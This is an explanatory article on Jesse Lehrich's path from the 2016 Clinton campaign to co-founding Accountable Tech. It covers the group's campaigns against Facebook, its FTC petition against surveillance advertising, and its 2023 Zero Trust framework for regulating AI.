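# Jesse Lehrich and Accountable Tech: from the 2016 Clinton campaign to AI policy

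## Democratic politics and the 2016 Clinton campaign

Jesse Lehrich is a US political communications specialist who was foreign policy spokesperson for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2020 Lehrich and the organiser Nicole Gill founded Accountable Tech, an advocacy group that pressed for limits on large technology companies. Lehrich first criticised social media companies and later those that build artificial intelligence (AI). Lehrich is one example of someone who reached AI policy through party politics and press work, without a background in computer science. In a 2023 news item about political advertising, reproduced on Accountable Tech's *In the News* page, the reporter still introduced Lehrich as a former Clinton spokesperson and the group as "left-leaning".

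### Political jobs, 2008 to 2020

The fullest dated account of Lehrich's early jobs is in *Hillary for America*, an unofficial directory of the Clinton campaign's staff, last updated in April 2023. Its first entry is an internship on Barack Obama's presidential campaign from August to November 2008. Lehrich graduated from Colorado College in 2011 with a degree in political science and joined GMMB, a political advertising firm, that September. Jim Margolis, one of the firm's senior partners, advised both of Obama's presidential campaigns and later Clinton's. Lehrich started at GMMB as an intern in media buying (purchasing advertising time and space), became a media assistant in December 2011, and was competitive manager from April 2012 to April 2013.

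Lehrich then spent a year as assistant press secretary at Organizing for Action (OFA), which was never part of Obama's government. *Barack Obama, Organizing for Action, and Executive-Centered Partisanship* (2017) traces OFA to the 2008 campaign organisation, Obama for America. During Obama's first term it was part of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's national organisation, under the name Organizing for America. After 2012 it became a separate nonprofit that campaigned for Obama's second-term aims, including immigration reform. The Associated Press (2018) reported that former Obama strategists and staff led the group, but that Obama had no official role in it.

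In May 2014 Lehrich moved to American Bridge 21st Century, first as press secretary and then as deputy communications director. American Bridge is a Democratic super PAC, which may raise unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. On 12 March 2015, a month before Clinton announced her campaign, The New York Times reported that Lehrich would be on the campaign's communications staff. None of these posts was in government, and Lehrich's work connected with Obama was for the 2008 campaign and OFA.

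After Clinton's defeat, Lehrich returned to OFA, where one of his early tasks was to answer an online rumour. On 13 February 2017 InfoWars, the website of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, ran a story, based on a New York Post article about OFA, that Obama was directing an "army" of more than 30,000 activists against Donald Trump from a house near the White House. When the fact-checking site Snopes asked OFA about the claim, Lehrich described volunteer-led chapters doing grassroots organising and added that "it's not a very diabolical endeavor". Snopes found that OFA was openly opposing Trump's policies, but saw no sign of a shadow White House.

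By 5 May 2017 Lehrich was OFA's communications director. The House of Representatives had voted the day before to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, and OFA joined three other progressive groups in organising more than 75 protest events. In the joint press release from Planned Parenthood Action Fund (2017), Lehrich called the vote "shameful" and credited grassroots pressure with making repeal so hard. The dated record of Lehrich's employment does not establish when Lehrich left OFA or what work, if any, came between that job and the spring of 2020. The next firm date is 2 June 2020, when Axios' *Nonprofit targets Facebook employees in new ad campaign* (2020) presented Accountable Tech as newly launched.

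### Speaking for a candidate on foreign policy

Large campaigns have separate staff for developing a candidate's positions and for explaining them to reporters. Clinton's Brooklyn headquarters had more than 900 employees, including sizeable teams for both. On the policy side, Jake Sullivan was a senior adviser, Laura Rosenberger ran the daily foreign policy work, and outside experts served in working groups on subjects such as counterterrorism and Russia. Lehrich worked in the communications department under Jennifer Palmieri. He started in rapid response, the unit that answers an opponent's remarks while they are still news.

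A foreign policy spokesperson in that arrangement learns the candidate's position from the advisers, puts it into quotable words, takes reporters' questions on it and replies when the opponent comments on the subject, but does not set policy. Hillary for America's *Clinton Campaign Statement on Donald Trump's Comments on Meeting with Putin* (2016) is an example of this work, though not Lehrich's own. Trump had said he could see himself meeting Russian president Vladimir Putin before taking office. Glen Caplin, a more senior spokesperson, answered that the meeting seemed unnecessary "since he's already repeating all his talking points". The roles of spokesperson and adviser also overlapped. Two days earlier, Hillary for America (2016) had issued a reply to Putin himself under the name of Sullivan, the policy adviser.

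### The tweet of 9 October 2016

Lehrich became widely known through a message about Captain Humayun Khan that the campaign had not planned. Khan, a Muslim American soldier, died serving in Iraq. His parents had appeared at the Democratic convention that summer, and Trump had drawn criticism for asking whether they wrote their own speech and why Khan's mother had barely spoken.

At the second presidential debate, in St. Louis on 9 October, a Muslim member of the audience asked about the rise of Islamophobia. In her answer, Clinton brought up Khan and Trump's attacks. Trump called Khan "an American hero" and then turned to Clinton's Senate vote for the Iraq war. He said that if he had been president, there would have been no US troops in Iraq and Khan "would be alive today." The argument depended on Trump having opposed the invasion, as he said he had. *A Hillary Clinton Spokesman Just Told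 Donald Trump to ‘Go F–k’ Himself* (Hackett, 2016) cites a 2002 interview in which he halfheartedly supported it.

Lehrich replied on Twitter, naming Trump's account, citing the claim about Khan and ending with "go f–k yourself". He soon apologized in a second tweet for "the clearly inappropriate nature and language of this personal tweet". Calling it personal did little to separate it from the campaign, since Lehrich was Clinton's spokesman on foreign policy, which included the Iraq war. Hackett's headline identified him as a Clinton spokesman, as did Garcia's, *After Khan remarks, Clinton's foreign policy spokesperson tells Trump to 'go f—k'*. Garcia also reported the Khan family's response, which made a similar complaint in milder language: "The only thing that Donald Trump sacrifices is the truth."

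Four years later, when The Washington Times (2020) covered one of Accountable Tech's first campaigns, it still introduced Lehrich as the Clinton staffer who had sworn at Trump.

### Russia's operation as the campaign saw it

The debate took place two days after the US government formally accused Russia of interfering in the election. Russia's operation had two parts. Hackers stole Democrats' emails and arranged to have them published, and people in Russia posed as Americans on social media and bought advertisements there. The public argument during the campaign was almost entirely about the emails.

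In June 2016, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike disclosed that the DNC had asked it to investigate a suspected breach dating back as far as the previous summer. CrowdStrike said it had found traces of two skilled hacking groups, both with ties to the Russian government. On 22 July, just before the Democratic convention, WikiLeaks released thousands of DNC emails. The Clinton campaign immediately blamed Russia, and its press secretary, Brian Fallon, spoke of "a consensus among experts". But WSVN's *Trump taunts claims that Russia hacked DNC emails for him* noted at the time that nobody had yet confirmed how the emails were stolen, or whether their release was connected to the breach CrowdStrike had found.

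Trump then made the hacking a larger story at a press conference on 27 July. *Trump Says He Hopes Russian Hackers Find Clinton's Deleted Emails* (Winsor, Hayden and colleagues, 2016) reports that he denied ever having spoken to Putin and said that if the Russians had hacked Clinton, they probably had "her 33,000 emails", adding "I hope they do". Clinton's side had deleted those emails from a private server.

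Over the following weeks, Democrats combined the charge that Russia was behind the theft with the charge that Trump was too close to Russia. In Hillary for America's *Statement from Robby Mook on Manafort's Resignation* (2016), the campaign manager treated the departure of Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, as an admission of improper links with pro-Kremlin figures. The Democratic National Committee's *Statement from Interim DNC Chair Donna Brazile* (2016) described the party as the victim of a crime by "Russian state-sponsored agents" and warned that more documents would probably come out.

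Until 7 October, the accusations against Russia had come from people trying to win an election or from a firm they were paying. That day, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence jointly attributed the hacking to the Russian government. In a statement from Hillary for America (2016), the campaign chairman, John Podesta, said the matter was now "beyond the shadow of any doubt". Also on 7 October, WikiLeaks began publishing emails from Podesta's account.

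The campaign's handling of that second release drew criticism from the left. Caplin would not comment on whether the Podesta emails were genuine and called their release "engineered by Vladimir Putin". Fallon urged reporters to look into direct coordination between Trump's associates, Russia and WikiLeaks. Truthdig's *Under Scrutiny for Leaked Emails, Hillary Clinton’s Campaign Directs Attention Toward Russia* presented this as an attempt to change the subject. The criticism had some merit, because a thief's identity has no bearing on whether a document is authentic. US intelligence agencies later reported no evident forgeries in what WikiLeaks had published.

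Lehrich's role in these months is unclear. Tech Policy Press' contributor biography, *Jesse Lehrich*, places Lehrich on "the team managing the response to Russia's information warfare operation" but gives no further detail. The statements quoted here went out under the names of more senior people, and nothing links Lehrich to a particular decision or text.

### What investigators established after the election

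In January 2017, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the first full official account of Russian interference in the election. *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* concluded that Putin had ordered an influence campaign to undermine faith in the US democratic process and damage Clinton. The agencies did not assess whether the campaign had changed the result.

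Special counsel Robert Mueller described the hacking in his *Report on the Investigation into Russian Interference in the 2016 Presidential Election* (2019). In March 2016 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, sent Clinton staff emails designed to trick them into giving up their passwords, and broke into accounts including Podesta's. In April they used stolen credentials to enter the network of the party's committee for House elections, and from there they reached the DNC's. From June onward they released some of the material through two fronts they had created, a website named DCLeaks and an invented hacker called Guccifer 2.0. They also passed documents to WikiLeaks. About five hours after Trump's remark of 27 July, GRU officers targeted Clinton's personal office for the first time. Fallon had suspected direct coordination, but Mueller did not establish that the Trump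 campaign had conspired or coordinated with the Russian government.

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, ran the social media branch. Its employees invented Americans and American political groups, built up followings for them over months or years, and by 2016 were using them to favour Trump and disparage Clinton. They also recruited real Americans, who did not know whom they were dealing with, to attend and help organise rallies. Mueller counted more than 3,500 Facebook advertisements, which cost about $100,000. Facebook traced 470 accounts to the company and estimated that their posts might have reached as many as 126 million people. That estimate includes anyone who may have had a single post appear on screen, so it measures exposure and not persuasion.

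Voters knew almost none of this before the election. Facebook first disclosed the Russian advertisements in September 2017, ten months after the vote. In 2019, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged in the second volume of *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* that the advertisements had mattered less than the unpaid posts.

### Moderation, recommendation and self-regulation

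The committee's point about unpaid posts drew attention to how the platforms themselves worked, which became Lehrich's subject. Content moderation means setting rules on what users may post and enforcing them by labeling posts, removing them or suspending accounts. The Russian accounts were hard to moderate because many of their posts on immigration or policing resembled what real Americans were writing, and the deception lay in who was posting. Moderation also raises the question of who should judge posts. The Washington Times reported that Facebook had given itself broader grounds for taking posts down before the 2020 election. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, had written to Facebook, Twitter and Google about what he saw as censorship of conservatives. Facebook answered that it did not ask its moderators about their politics, and Lee found the companies' replies "completely unpersuasive".

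A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses and ranks what each user of a platform sees. It typically uses what a person has clicked, shared or lingered over to predict which posts they will react to, and puts those near the top. The algorithm largely determines how many people see a post that moderation leaves up. A fake group with no advertising budget could therefore reach a large audience if its posts provoked enough response. In 2020 Columbia Journalism Review quoted a campaigner named González, who had made a stronger complaint to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, during an advertising boycott. González said that Facebook's algorithms "still drive people to hate groups and hateful content" because such material keeps people on the site and the company earns money from their attention. The accusation was made during a dispute and had no measurement behind it, but its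 reasoning about incentives recurs throughout the later campaigns against the platforms.

Self-regulation means that companies set and police their own rules, with no legal penalty for breaking them. For example, Facebook chose the dates and terms of its plan to refuse new political advertisements in the last week before the 2020 election, and it could legally have dropped the plan.

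## Founding Accountable Tech and pressing social media companies, 2020 to 2022

Lehrich and Nicole Gill announced Accountable Tech on 27 May 2020, just over five months before the presidential election. They wanted technology companies to fight "the proliferation of online misinformation, deception, and manipulation", according to *Twitter becomes Trump’s latest enemy after it tags his claims as false* (2020), a news item on Accountable Tech's website.

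Lehrich's explanation was that the companies would not change by themselves. In Accountable Tech's *Frustration and bewilderment*, a news item about friction between Facebook and Joe Biden's campaign, he complained of "cosmetic tweaks" and said he had "zero expectation" of changes large enough "to prevent another catastrophe". He did not name the earlier catastrophe, but he most likely meant the Russian operation of 2016.

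Gill had worked on national campaigns for marriage equality, progressive tax reform and the defence of the Affordable Care Act, according to *Nicole Gill*, her contributor biography at Tech Policy Press. Solon (2020), in *Months before it starts, Facebook's oversight board is already under fire*, names her as founder of the 2017 Tax March, a protest demanding that Trump publish his tax returns.

Gill, the executive director, ran the organisation and its strategy. Lehrich did not lead the group in these years, but he often spoke in the press and signed a 2021 legal filing as "Co-founder and Senior Advisor". Gill also spoke publicly for the group.

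### Who paid for it

Accountable Tech was not a separate legal entity. Axios' *Dark money fights dark money* (2021) identified its legal umbrella as the North Fund, a progressive nonprofit founded in late 2018. As a fiscal sponsor, the North Fund lent projects its legal status and handled their accounting and payroll. Sponsored projects do not file their own financial returns with the tax authorities, so the public cannot look up what they received or from whom.

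Two conservative outlets confirmed the arrangement from corporate records in Washington. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Shape-Shifting DC Dark Money Group Disguising Liberal Campaigns Across the Country* reported that Accountable Tech was a registered trade name of the North Fund, and concluded that it and similar groups did not "actually exist". That goes too far, since Accountable Tech's named leaders ran campaigns and filed legal documents. The Washington Examiner's *Democratic-tied dark money network Arabella Advisors behind ‘youth’ tech lobbying groups* (2023) also called it a North Fund trade name.

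The budget of the sponsor, the North Fund, rose from $9.3 million in 2019 to nearly $50 million in 2020, according to Montana state records obtained by Axios. The fund reported $66 million in income on its 2020 tax filing, over 93 percent of it from donors who gave more than $1 million each. Americans for Public Trust, a watchdog with conservative ties, used other nonprofits' grant records to trace $19.3 million to the Sixteen Thirty Fund and more than $11 million to the New Venture Fund. Those two funds do not disclose their donors either, and the source of more than half the North Fund's 2020 income remains unexplained. Gill had an earlier link to the Sixteen Thirty Fund through the Tax March, which *Nicole Gill*, a profile on the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch, places under that fund.

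None of these totals is Accountable Tech's own income. The North Fund also paid for ballot campaigns on marijuana, paid leave and redistricting, and passed nearly $18 million to other groups in 2020. Its president, Jim Gerstein, told Axios that it followed all disclosure rules and that "donors decide for themselves whether to disclose their contributions". The complaint that Accountable Tech's funders were undisclosed is therefore correct, but the filings do not show which donor paid for which campaign.

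### The campaign against Facebook's Oversight Board

After its June advertisements aimed at Facebook's employees, the group turned to the company's new Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts to whom users could appeal when Facebook took down their posts. Mark Zuckerberg had suggested the idea in April 2018 as a kind of "supreme court", and in June 2019 he promised a launch by the end of that year. By mid-2020 the board had members but was not due to start work until "late fall".

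On 30 June 2020 Accountable Tech (2020) published *Move Slow and Fake Things*, a report on the limits of Facebook's Oversight Board. At first the board could hear appeals only about posts that Facebook had removed. It had no authority over the company's ranking algorithms, its rulings would not set binding precedents, and Facebook could treat its views on wider policy as advice. Lehrich told Solon that the delay and the bylaws left the board "totally unable to have any impact before the 2020 election".

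A spokeswoman for the board replied that its timetable had not changed during 2020. She said that Facebook's staff could already refer posts the company had left up, and that within months users would be able to appeal such decisions too. She had answered the charge of a new delay, but a ruling before the election was no more likely, because the board had up to 90 days to decide a case.

Accountable Tech spent $25,000 on advertisements to tell the board's US members to "speak up or step down". Lehrich said the aim was not to attack anyone personally, but that is hard to reconcile with the advertisement about Michael McConnell, a Stanford law professor who had read out a racial slur while quoting a source in class. In it, the group said he "has to go", regardless of what powers Facebook gave the board.

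The letter of 20 July made a better case. Accountable Tech and nine other organisations, among them the Sierra Club, Free Press and Indivisible, asked the five US members of Facebook's Oversight Board to demand "real authority to act now" or resign publicly. The letter, published in full in Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020), relied partly on Facebook's own civil rights audit, released twelve days earlier. The auditors had found that the board's narrow jurisdiction "makes it impossible" for it to review election content meaningfully. The signers also cited a ProPublica finding that nearly half of the top-performing Facebook posts about voting by mail since April were false or misleading.

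Lehrich had been right about the timing, and Facebook did not speed the board up. Abril (2020) reported in *Facebook's fight against outside oversight* on 29 October that the board had begun taking appeals the week before.

### The Election Integrity Roadmap

On 10 September 2020 the group published its Election Integrity Roadmap, a set of temporary measures for the last weeks of the election campaign and the vote count. It said the measures built on policies and tools that the platforms already had, and launched a two-month, $250,000 advertising campaign to support them (Accountable Tech 2020). One backer, the former Federal Election Commission chair Ann Ravel, said the group was asking companies to regulate themselves more strictly because only Congress could set clear laws, and it would not do so in two months.

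The first measure was a strike system. As early voting began, accounts that repeatedly spread falsehoods would lose reach in stages, so the worst offenders would have smaller audiences by the most volatile weeks.

The second was a corps of "Platform Poll Watchers". The Washington Times reported that the group wanted platforms to begin appointing them the following Monday, and described their job as flagging objectionable content. Accountable Tech described them as state election directors and nonprofits with expertise in voting rights, election law or disinformation, who would promote reliable information and answer false stories in real time.

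Third, Facebook and Twitter would switch off algorithmic curation from 20 October through the election. Ashley Boyd of Mozilla, another backer, complained that platforms sometimes amplified disinformation through their "recommendation engines". With curation off, people could still post false claims to their followers, but the software would no longer spread those claims further when they provoked a reaction.

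The last measure, preclearance, was the most contentious. On election day, 3 November, software would flag posts about the election from accounts with 250,000 or more followers, and human reviewers would check them before publication. This was meant to stop incitement to violence or false claims about the vote from reaching a large audience before moderators saw them.

Facebook took different steps. Besides its pause on new political advertisements, it planned an operations centre to remove content quickly in the final 72 hours, and announced that it would act against candidates who claimed victory too early. These measures covered advertising or posts already published, and did not include holding posts from large accounts for review. Facebook had announced the advertising pause and the operations centre by the day the Roadmap came out, so Accountable Tech cannot take credit for either.

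The Washington Times objected that preclearance seemed to undermine the internet's "orientation toward free speech". Human Rights Watch, which had no stake in the contest, raised a similar concern about the platforms' policies in general. In *Can Social Media Platforms Stop Electoral Disinformation and Respect Free Speech* (2020), it warned that even well-meant private efforts against election misinformation could silence political expression and dissent. It wanted restrictions to be necessary, proportionate and transparent, with a meaningful remedy for users.

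Lehrich told Axios that on questions of truth, hate or democracy "being neutral is nothing to be proud of." That answers a company that treats a false polling date and a true one as two opinions, but it is a much weaker argument for preclearance, where the problem is who decides and how fast. On election night, a reviewer might have minutes to judge a claim about an unfinished count. The reviewer might wrongly delay a news report or an official's correction, which might no longer be useful by the time anyone reversed the mistake.

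The plan partly met the objection, since preclearance covered only one day and the follower threshold applied to large accounts regardless of their politics. But the plan gave more power over political speech to companies that Lehrich did not trust. Sahar Massachi, a former engineer on Facebook's election integrity team, endorsed the Roadmap on condition that platforms enforced rules "fairly, consistently" and without favouring the powerful, but Accountable Tech's other campaigns were based on the belief that platforms did not do this.

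### Zients, Trump and the charge of partisanship

Accountable Tech called itself "nonpartisan", which was accurate only in the sense that it belonged to no party. Its founders and most of its allies came from Democratic and progressive politics, and The Washington Times described the group as trying to help "dethrone" Trump.

Soon after the election, Lehrich criticised Biden's choice of Jeffrey Zients, a former Facebook board member, to coordinate the coronavirus response. In Accountable Tech's *Biden coronavirus appointee has cut ties with Facebook, transition team says* (2020), Lehrich called Zients a "talented problem-solver" but wanted him to sell the Facebook shares he had earned as a director. Lehrich argued that Facebook had amplified misinformation about vaccines, so an official working on the pandemic should have no financial interest in the company. He also asked Zients to hire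 a misinformation expert to deal with social media platforms. The transition team replied that Zients had already cut his ties with Facebook.

The group was less even-handed about Trump. Facebook and Twitter had suspended his accounts in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the Capitol. When his return was under discussion in 2022, Lehrich warned that it would bring back a world in which political discourse was "perpetually upended by his tweets", according to Accountable Tech's *Smeared as a Groomer, a Michigan Democrat Goes on Offense* (2022). This is a weaker reason than incitement for keeping a politician off a platform, because many politicians want to dominate the news and any moderation rule against it would affect all of them. In May 2022 Accountable Tech organised a corporate boycott to protest Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. The Washington Free Beacon saw the boycott as pressure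 to restrict conservatives' speech.

The charge of partisanship fairly describes the group's politics and whom it most often opposed. It is little help in judging whether any given proposal was sound, and it applies least to the group's largest project of the period, which would have restricted Democratic advertisers as much as Republican ones.

### From individual posts to the business model

The Oversight Board campaign had already led the group toward that project. In an email to supporters, Accountable Tech complained that the board could only remove or restore individual pieces of content and had no power over Facebook's algorithm or its "toxic business model of surveillance advertising". It also objected that Facebook "wholly financed" the board. Critics could have made a similar argument about Accountable Tech's own funding and independence.

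Surveillance advertising targets individuals using personal data collected about them. The longer people stay on a site, the more data they leave behind, which makes the next advertisement easier to target and more valuable. This strengthens the incentive González had complained of during the 2020 advertising boycott, to promote hateful posts because they hold people's attention. Moderators can remove individual posts, but that doesn't change the incentive to promote them.

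This approach also avoided much of the free speech problem, because limiting how companies use personal data doesn't require anyone to decide whether a post is true.

In Accountable Tech's *Dozens of Key Stakeholders Formally Urge FTC to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (2022), Lehrich recalled that a ban had "seemed radical" a year earlier, at about the start of 2021. By 2022, he thought, people were arguing mainly over the best way to get one.

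### The petition to the Federal Trade Commission

On 28 September 2021 Accountable Tech (2021) announced that it had petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, to ban surveillance advertising. Gill and Lehrich both signed the *Petition for Rulemaking to Prohibit Surveillance Advertising* (Accountable Tech, 2021). About one of the petition's 64 pages dealt with misinformation, the group's founding concern, and most of the rest dealt with monopoly.

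Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws both "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress has put heavy procedural requirements on rules about unfair or deceptive practices, but not on rules about competition, so Accountable Tech based its petition on competition. Section 6 lets the agency make rules to carry out the act, and a federal appeals court held in 1973 that this covers binding rules under Section 5. But the FTC had used its competition power to make a rule only once, in 1967, for the men's and boys' clothing industry. The petitioners argued that the agency could still use the power because "dormant" is "distinct from defunct".

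The petitioners then had to show that surveillance advertising was unfair to competitors. They described a loop in which a company with a huge number of users extracts more data from them, combines it across its services, and uses the advantage to shut out rivals, gaining still more users and data. Smaller companies, they argued, must also track people to keep up. Since users give data and attention in exchange for "free" services, the petitioners treated each loss of privacy as a price rise that people would refuse in a competitive market. By their figures, Facebook and Google held about three-quarters of the US digital advertising market, which had grown from $9.6 billion in 2004 to $140 billion in 2020.

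They argued that fines and lawsuits had not broken the loop, so they asked for a bright-line rule, a clear prohibition that leaves little to case-by-case judgment. The rule would bar platforms from using personal data to deliver advertisements. Platforms could still show an advertisement for running shoes to someone who searched for running shoes, or beside an article about marathons. The group also favored clear prohibitions in its 2023 Zero Trust framework for AI.

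The petitioners also offered a milder version of the ban. A website could use data from its users' visits to target advertisements at them, but could not combine that data with information from other services. Very large platforms would still face the full ban. The petitioners accepted that this version might let some harm continue, but said it would preserve a source of revenue for smaller publishers. Their concession exposes a gap in the argument for a total ban. The argument rests on the conduct of a few dominant companies, but the ban would apply to every platform that uses personal data for advertising.

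Business groups attacked the proposal on economic and legal grounds. The IAB (2022), the trade association for online advertising, denied that data-driven advertising limits competition and warned of harm to the several million businesses that advertise online. How much they would lose is uncertain. The FTC later cited research suggesting that matching ads to a page's content may be as cost-effective as targeting people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Petition for Rulemaking by Accountable Tech* (2022) that the agency could not grant what was in effect a request for "privacy rules under another name". Much of the harm the petitioners described was to privacy, and relying on competition law let them avoid the stricter procedure.

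Dozens of organisations and more than 2,000 individuals wrote in support, among them the American Academy of Pediatrics, Amnesty International and Consumer Reports. So did some companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, including the search engines DuckDuckGo and Neeva, which competed with Google. Neeva's founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, had once run Google's advertising business.

### What became of the petition

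The FTC invited public comments on the petition in December 2021 without initially granting or rejecting it. In the notice, listed in Justia's *Federal Trade Commission December 27, 2021* (2021), the agency stated that publication did not affect the petition's "final disposition". On 11 August 2022 its commissioners voted 3–2 to open a broader inquiry into how companies collect, use and protect consumer data (FTC, 2022).

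The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) acknowledged in a footnote that Accountable Tech's concerns overlapped with the inquiry. But the agency proceeded mainly under its power over unfair or deceptive practices, the slower route that the petitioners had tried to avoid. It also invited comments on competition, but proposed no ban. In a statement published by Accountable Tech (2022), Lehrich called the inquiry a "critical first step". He also made a new argument, that since the Supreme Court had overturned Roe v. Wade, prosecutors could use companies' data against people who sought or provided abortions.

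The inquiry never produced a rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked the government to eliminate it, listing its status as "awaiting vote". In September 2025 the FTC still counted it among "potential" rules. It is missing from the corresponding list in the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026), but that list covers only rules likely to affect small businesses and other small entities, and omission from it is not a formal withdrawal. By then the agency's leadership had turned against rulemaking in general. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the FTC described its job as that of "a cop on the beat for our markets" and blamed the previous administration for "overactive rulemaking".

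## Lehrich's case for regulating AI, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the largest technology companies were rushing out rival chatbots. In early 2023 Lehrich said the race showed "how far behind Congress is when it comes to regulating technology", according to Accountable Tech's *Congress has had a hands-off approach to Big Tech* (2023). He also spoke of "the cost of their failure", most likely meaning social media, where Congress had passed no general privacy law and the platforms had largely written their own rules.

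Lehrich's case for regulating AI was mostly the same as his earlier case against the platforms. The government had already trusted technology companies to regulate themselves, and he saw no reason to expect a better result if it did so again with AI.

Others in Washington were more patient. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a good impression at a Senate hearing that spring. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) quotes a person who had heard senior people suggest that, since Altman seemed like a good guy, "maybe we just let it play out". In July, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and others agreed to voluntary safety commitments, including letting independent security experts test their systems.

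### The Zero Trust framework

On 10 August 2023 Accountable Tech published "Zero Trust AI Governance" with the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The name comes from computer security, where a "zero trust" network checks every user and device instead of assuming those already inside are safe. The groups released it the day before DEF CON, a hacker convention where the public would try to expose flaws in AI companies' models. The companies had agreed to this at the White House's urging.

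In the launch statement from Accountable Tech (2023), Lehrich called it a "fiction" that AI is too complex and fast-moving to regulate. He argued that the government had to act quickly because the systems were opaque and could have such large effects. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, drew the comparison with social media more directly, saying the lesson of "the past decade of tech-enabled crises" was that voluntary commitments could not replace enforceable rules.

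It is unclear how much of the text Lehrich wrote. CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public* names Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, as one of the text's authors, and a listing on Accountable Tech's website carries Zach Praiss's name.

*Robot Regulations*, an article in the South Carolina Law Review, takes the opposite view of the comparison with social media, arguing that rules on generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) should be kept separate from criticism of big social networks and aimed narrowly at particular harms. This is a good objection to copying rules from one technology to the other, since a platform mostly ranks what other people write and a chatbot produces the text itself. It is a weaker objection to Lehrich's point about incentives, because Google and Meta were in both businesses, and in both they could gain from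 releasing a product early while other people bore much of the harm. However, a bad record on social media does not show which AI rules would work.

### Existing laws and clear prohibitions

The groups' first principle was to enforce existing laws, because people were already being harmed and new laws would take time. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program makes the choice. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) lists seven anti-discrimination and credit laws that apply in this way.

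The groups also wanted the FTC to pursue privacy abuses and false claims about AI products. They praised its practice of making companies delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. Deletion takes away what a company gained, even if the company is rich enough to treat a fine as a cost of doing business. The groups also urged the agency to address competition through the inquiry into commercial surveillance it opened in 2022.

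The groups also argued that Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, should not protect generative AI, and they asked officials to support people who sued over AI's harms. The case for regulating AI is stronger here than the case against the platforms, because a chatbot's developer cannot say, as Facebook can, that a user wrote the offending text.

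Little in this principle was new, since four federal agencies, including the FTC, had said in April 2023 that they would apply their existing powers to automated systems. The principle's weakness is that enforcement usually begins after the harm is done, and the agency or the injured person has to prove the case.

The second principle was to set bright-line rules. The groups distrusted complicated regimes, especially those relying mainly on audits by the company itself or a contractor it pays. They thought such regimes strengthened the largest companies, burdened small ones and made the law harder to enforce.

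Some uses of AI would be illegal however well the software worked:

- inferring people's emotions or psychological states from their bodies or behaviour
- predictive policing
- identifying people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data, including in public spaces
- social scoring
- hiring, firing and managing workers entirely by machine

The groups proposed that companies be allowed to collect sensitive personal data only where strictly necessary for a service the person had requested, and be barred from sharing most personal data or using it for another purpose. They repeated Accountable Tech's demand for a ban on surveillance advertising. They also saw data limits as a way to promote competition, because the biggest companies' stores of personal data gave those companies an advantage in AI.

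The groups' most drastic proposal was to bar dominant cloud providers from owning, or having a financial interest in, large-scale commercial AI products. Cloud providers rent out computing power over the internet, and training and running a large AI model takes a great deal of it. The groups wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had captured a $500 billion cloud market. Under the proposal, Google would have had to choose between its cloud business and its chatbot, and Microsoft between its cloud business and its stake in OpenAI.

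The groups pointed out that the United States had separated businesses this way before, in railroads, banking and telecommunications. Those precedents make the idea feasible, but do not show that it would make AI safer. The groups argued that cloud owners rushed out unfinished products to keep their lead. But OpenAI, which started the race Lehrich complained of, was not a dominant cloud provider, although Microsoft funded it.

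### A chatbot under the framework

The third principle would shift the burden of proof from regulators and users to companies, which "should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". The groups wanted rules on what a company must test, document or prove before it releases an AI system, and further duties after release.

A company building a general-purpose chatbot would first have to make sure its training data complied with the privacy rules. It would then have to document how it had looked for reasonably foreseeable harms, which might include false accusations against real people or a recipe for poison, and how it proposed to address each one, where possible. The groups did not prescribe particular tests, because a chatbot needs different tests from a program that screens job applicants or looks for early signs of disease.

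The company would also have to show that the chatbot worked as advertised and that it met the five protections in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. These cover safety and effectiveness, discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Regulators could inspect the system, ask for more tests or order changes before approving it. After approval, a public version of the company's documentation would go into a federal database.

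After releasing the chatbot, the company would have to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, what it was for and roughly how it worked. It would also have to offer any available way to opt out or reach a human. Every year it would have to assess the chatbot's effects on civil rights and privacy. The assessments would be public, and outside auditors with full access to the system and its data would check them. The company would also have to report serious risks quickly and give users an easy way to complain.

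Other duties would apply specifically to generative AI. The company would have to follow common standards for showing where AI-made media came from. The law would ban uses such as spreading fake sexual images of someone without their consent, deceiving people to keep them from voting, and impersonating someone to commit fraud.

The yearly audits are consistent with the groups' distrust of auditing, since the auditors would be independent and companies would also need government approval. The approval stage is a larger problem because it has few bright-line rules. Officials would have to judge which harms a company should have foreseen and how much protection was enough. That could become the kind of long, complicated process the groups accused the industry of favouring.

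### Extinction warnings and drug approval

The groups accused the industry's leaders of having "played up the long-term threat" of human extinction to look thoughtful while delaying regulation. Later, they used the industry's warnings to argue for strict rules, describing advanced AI systems as able to do widespread harm soon, "according to their makers", and as carrying "existential risk in the longer term".

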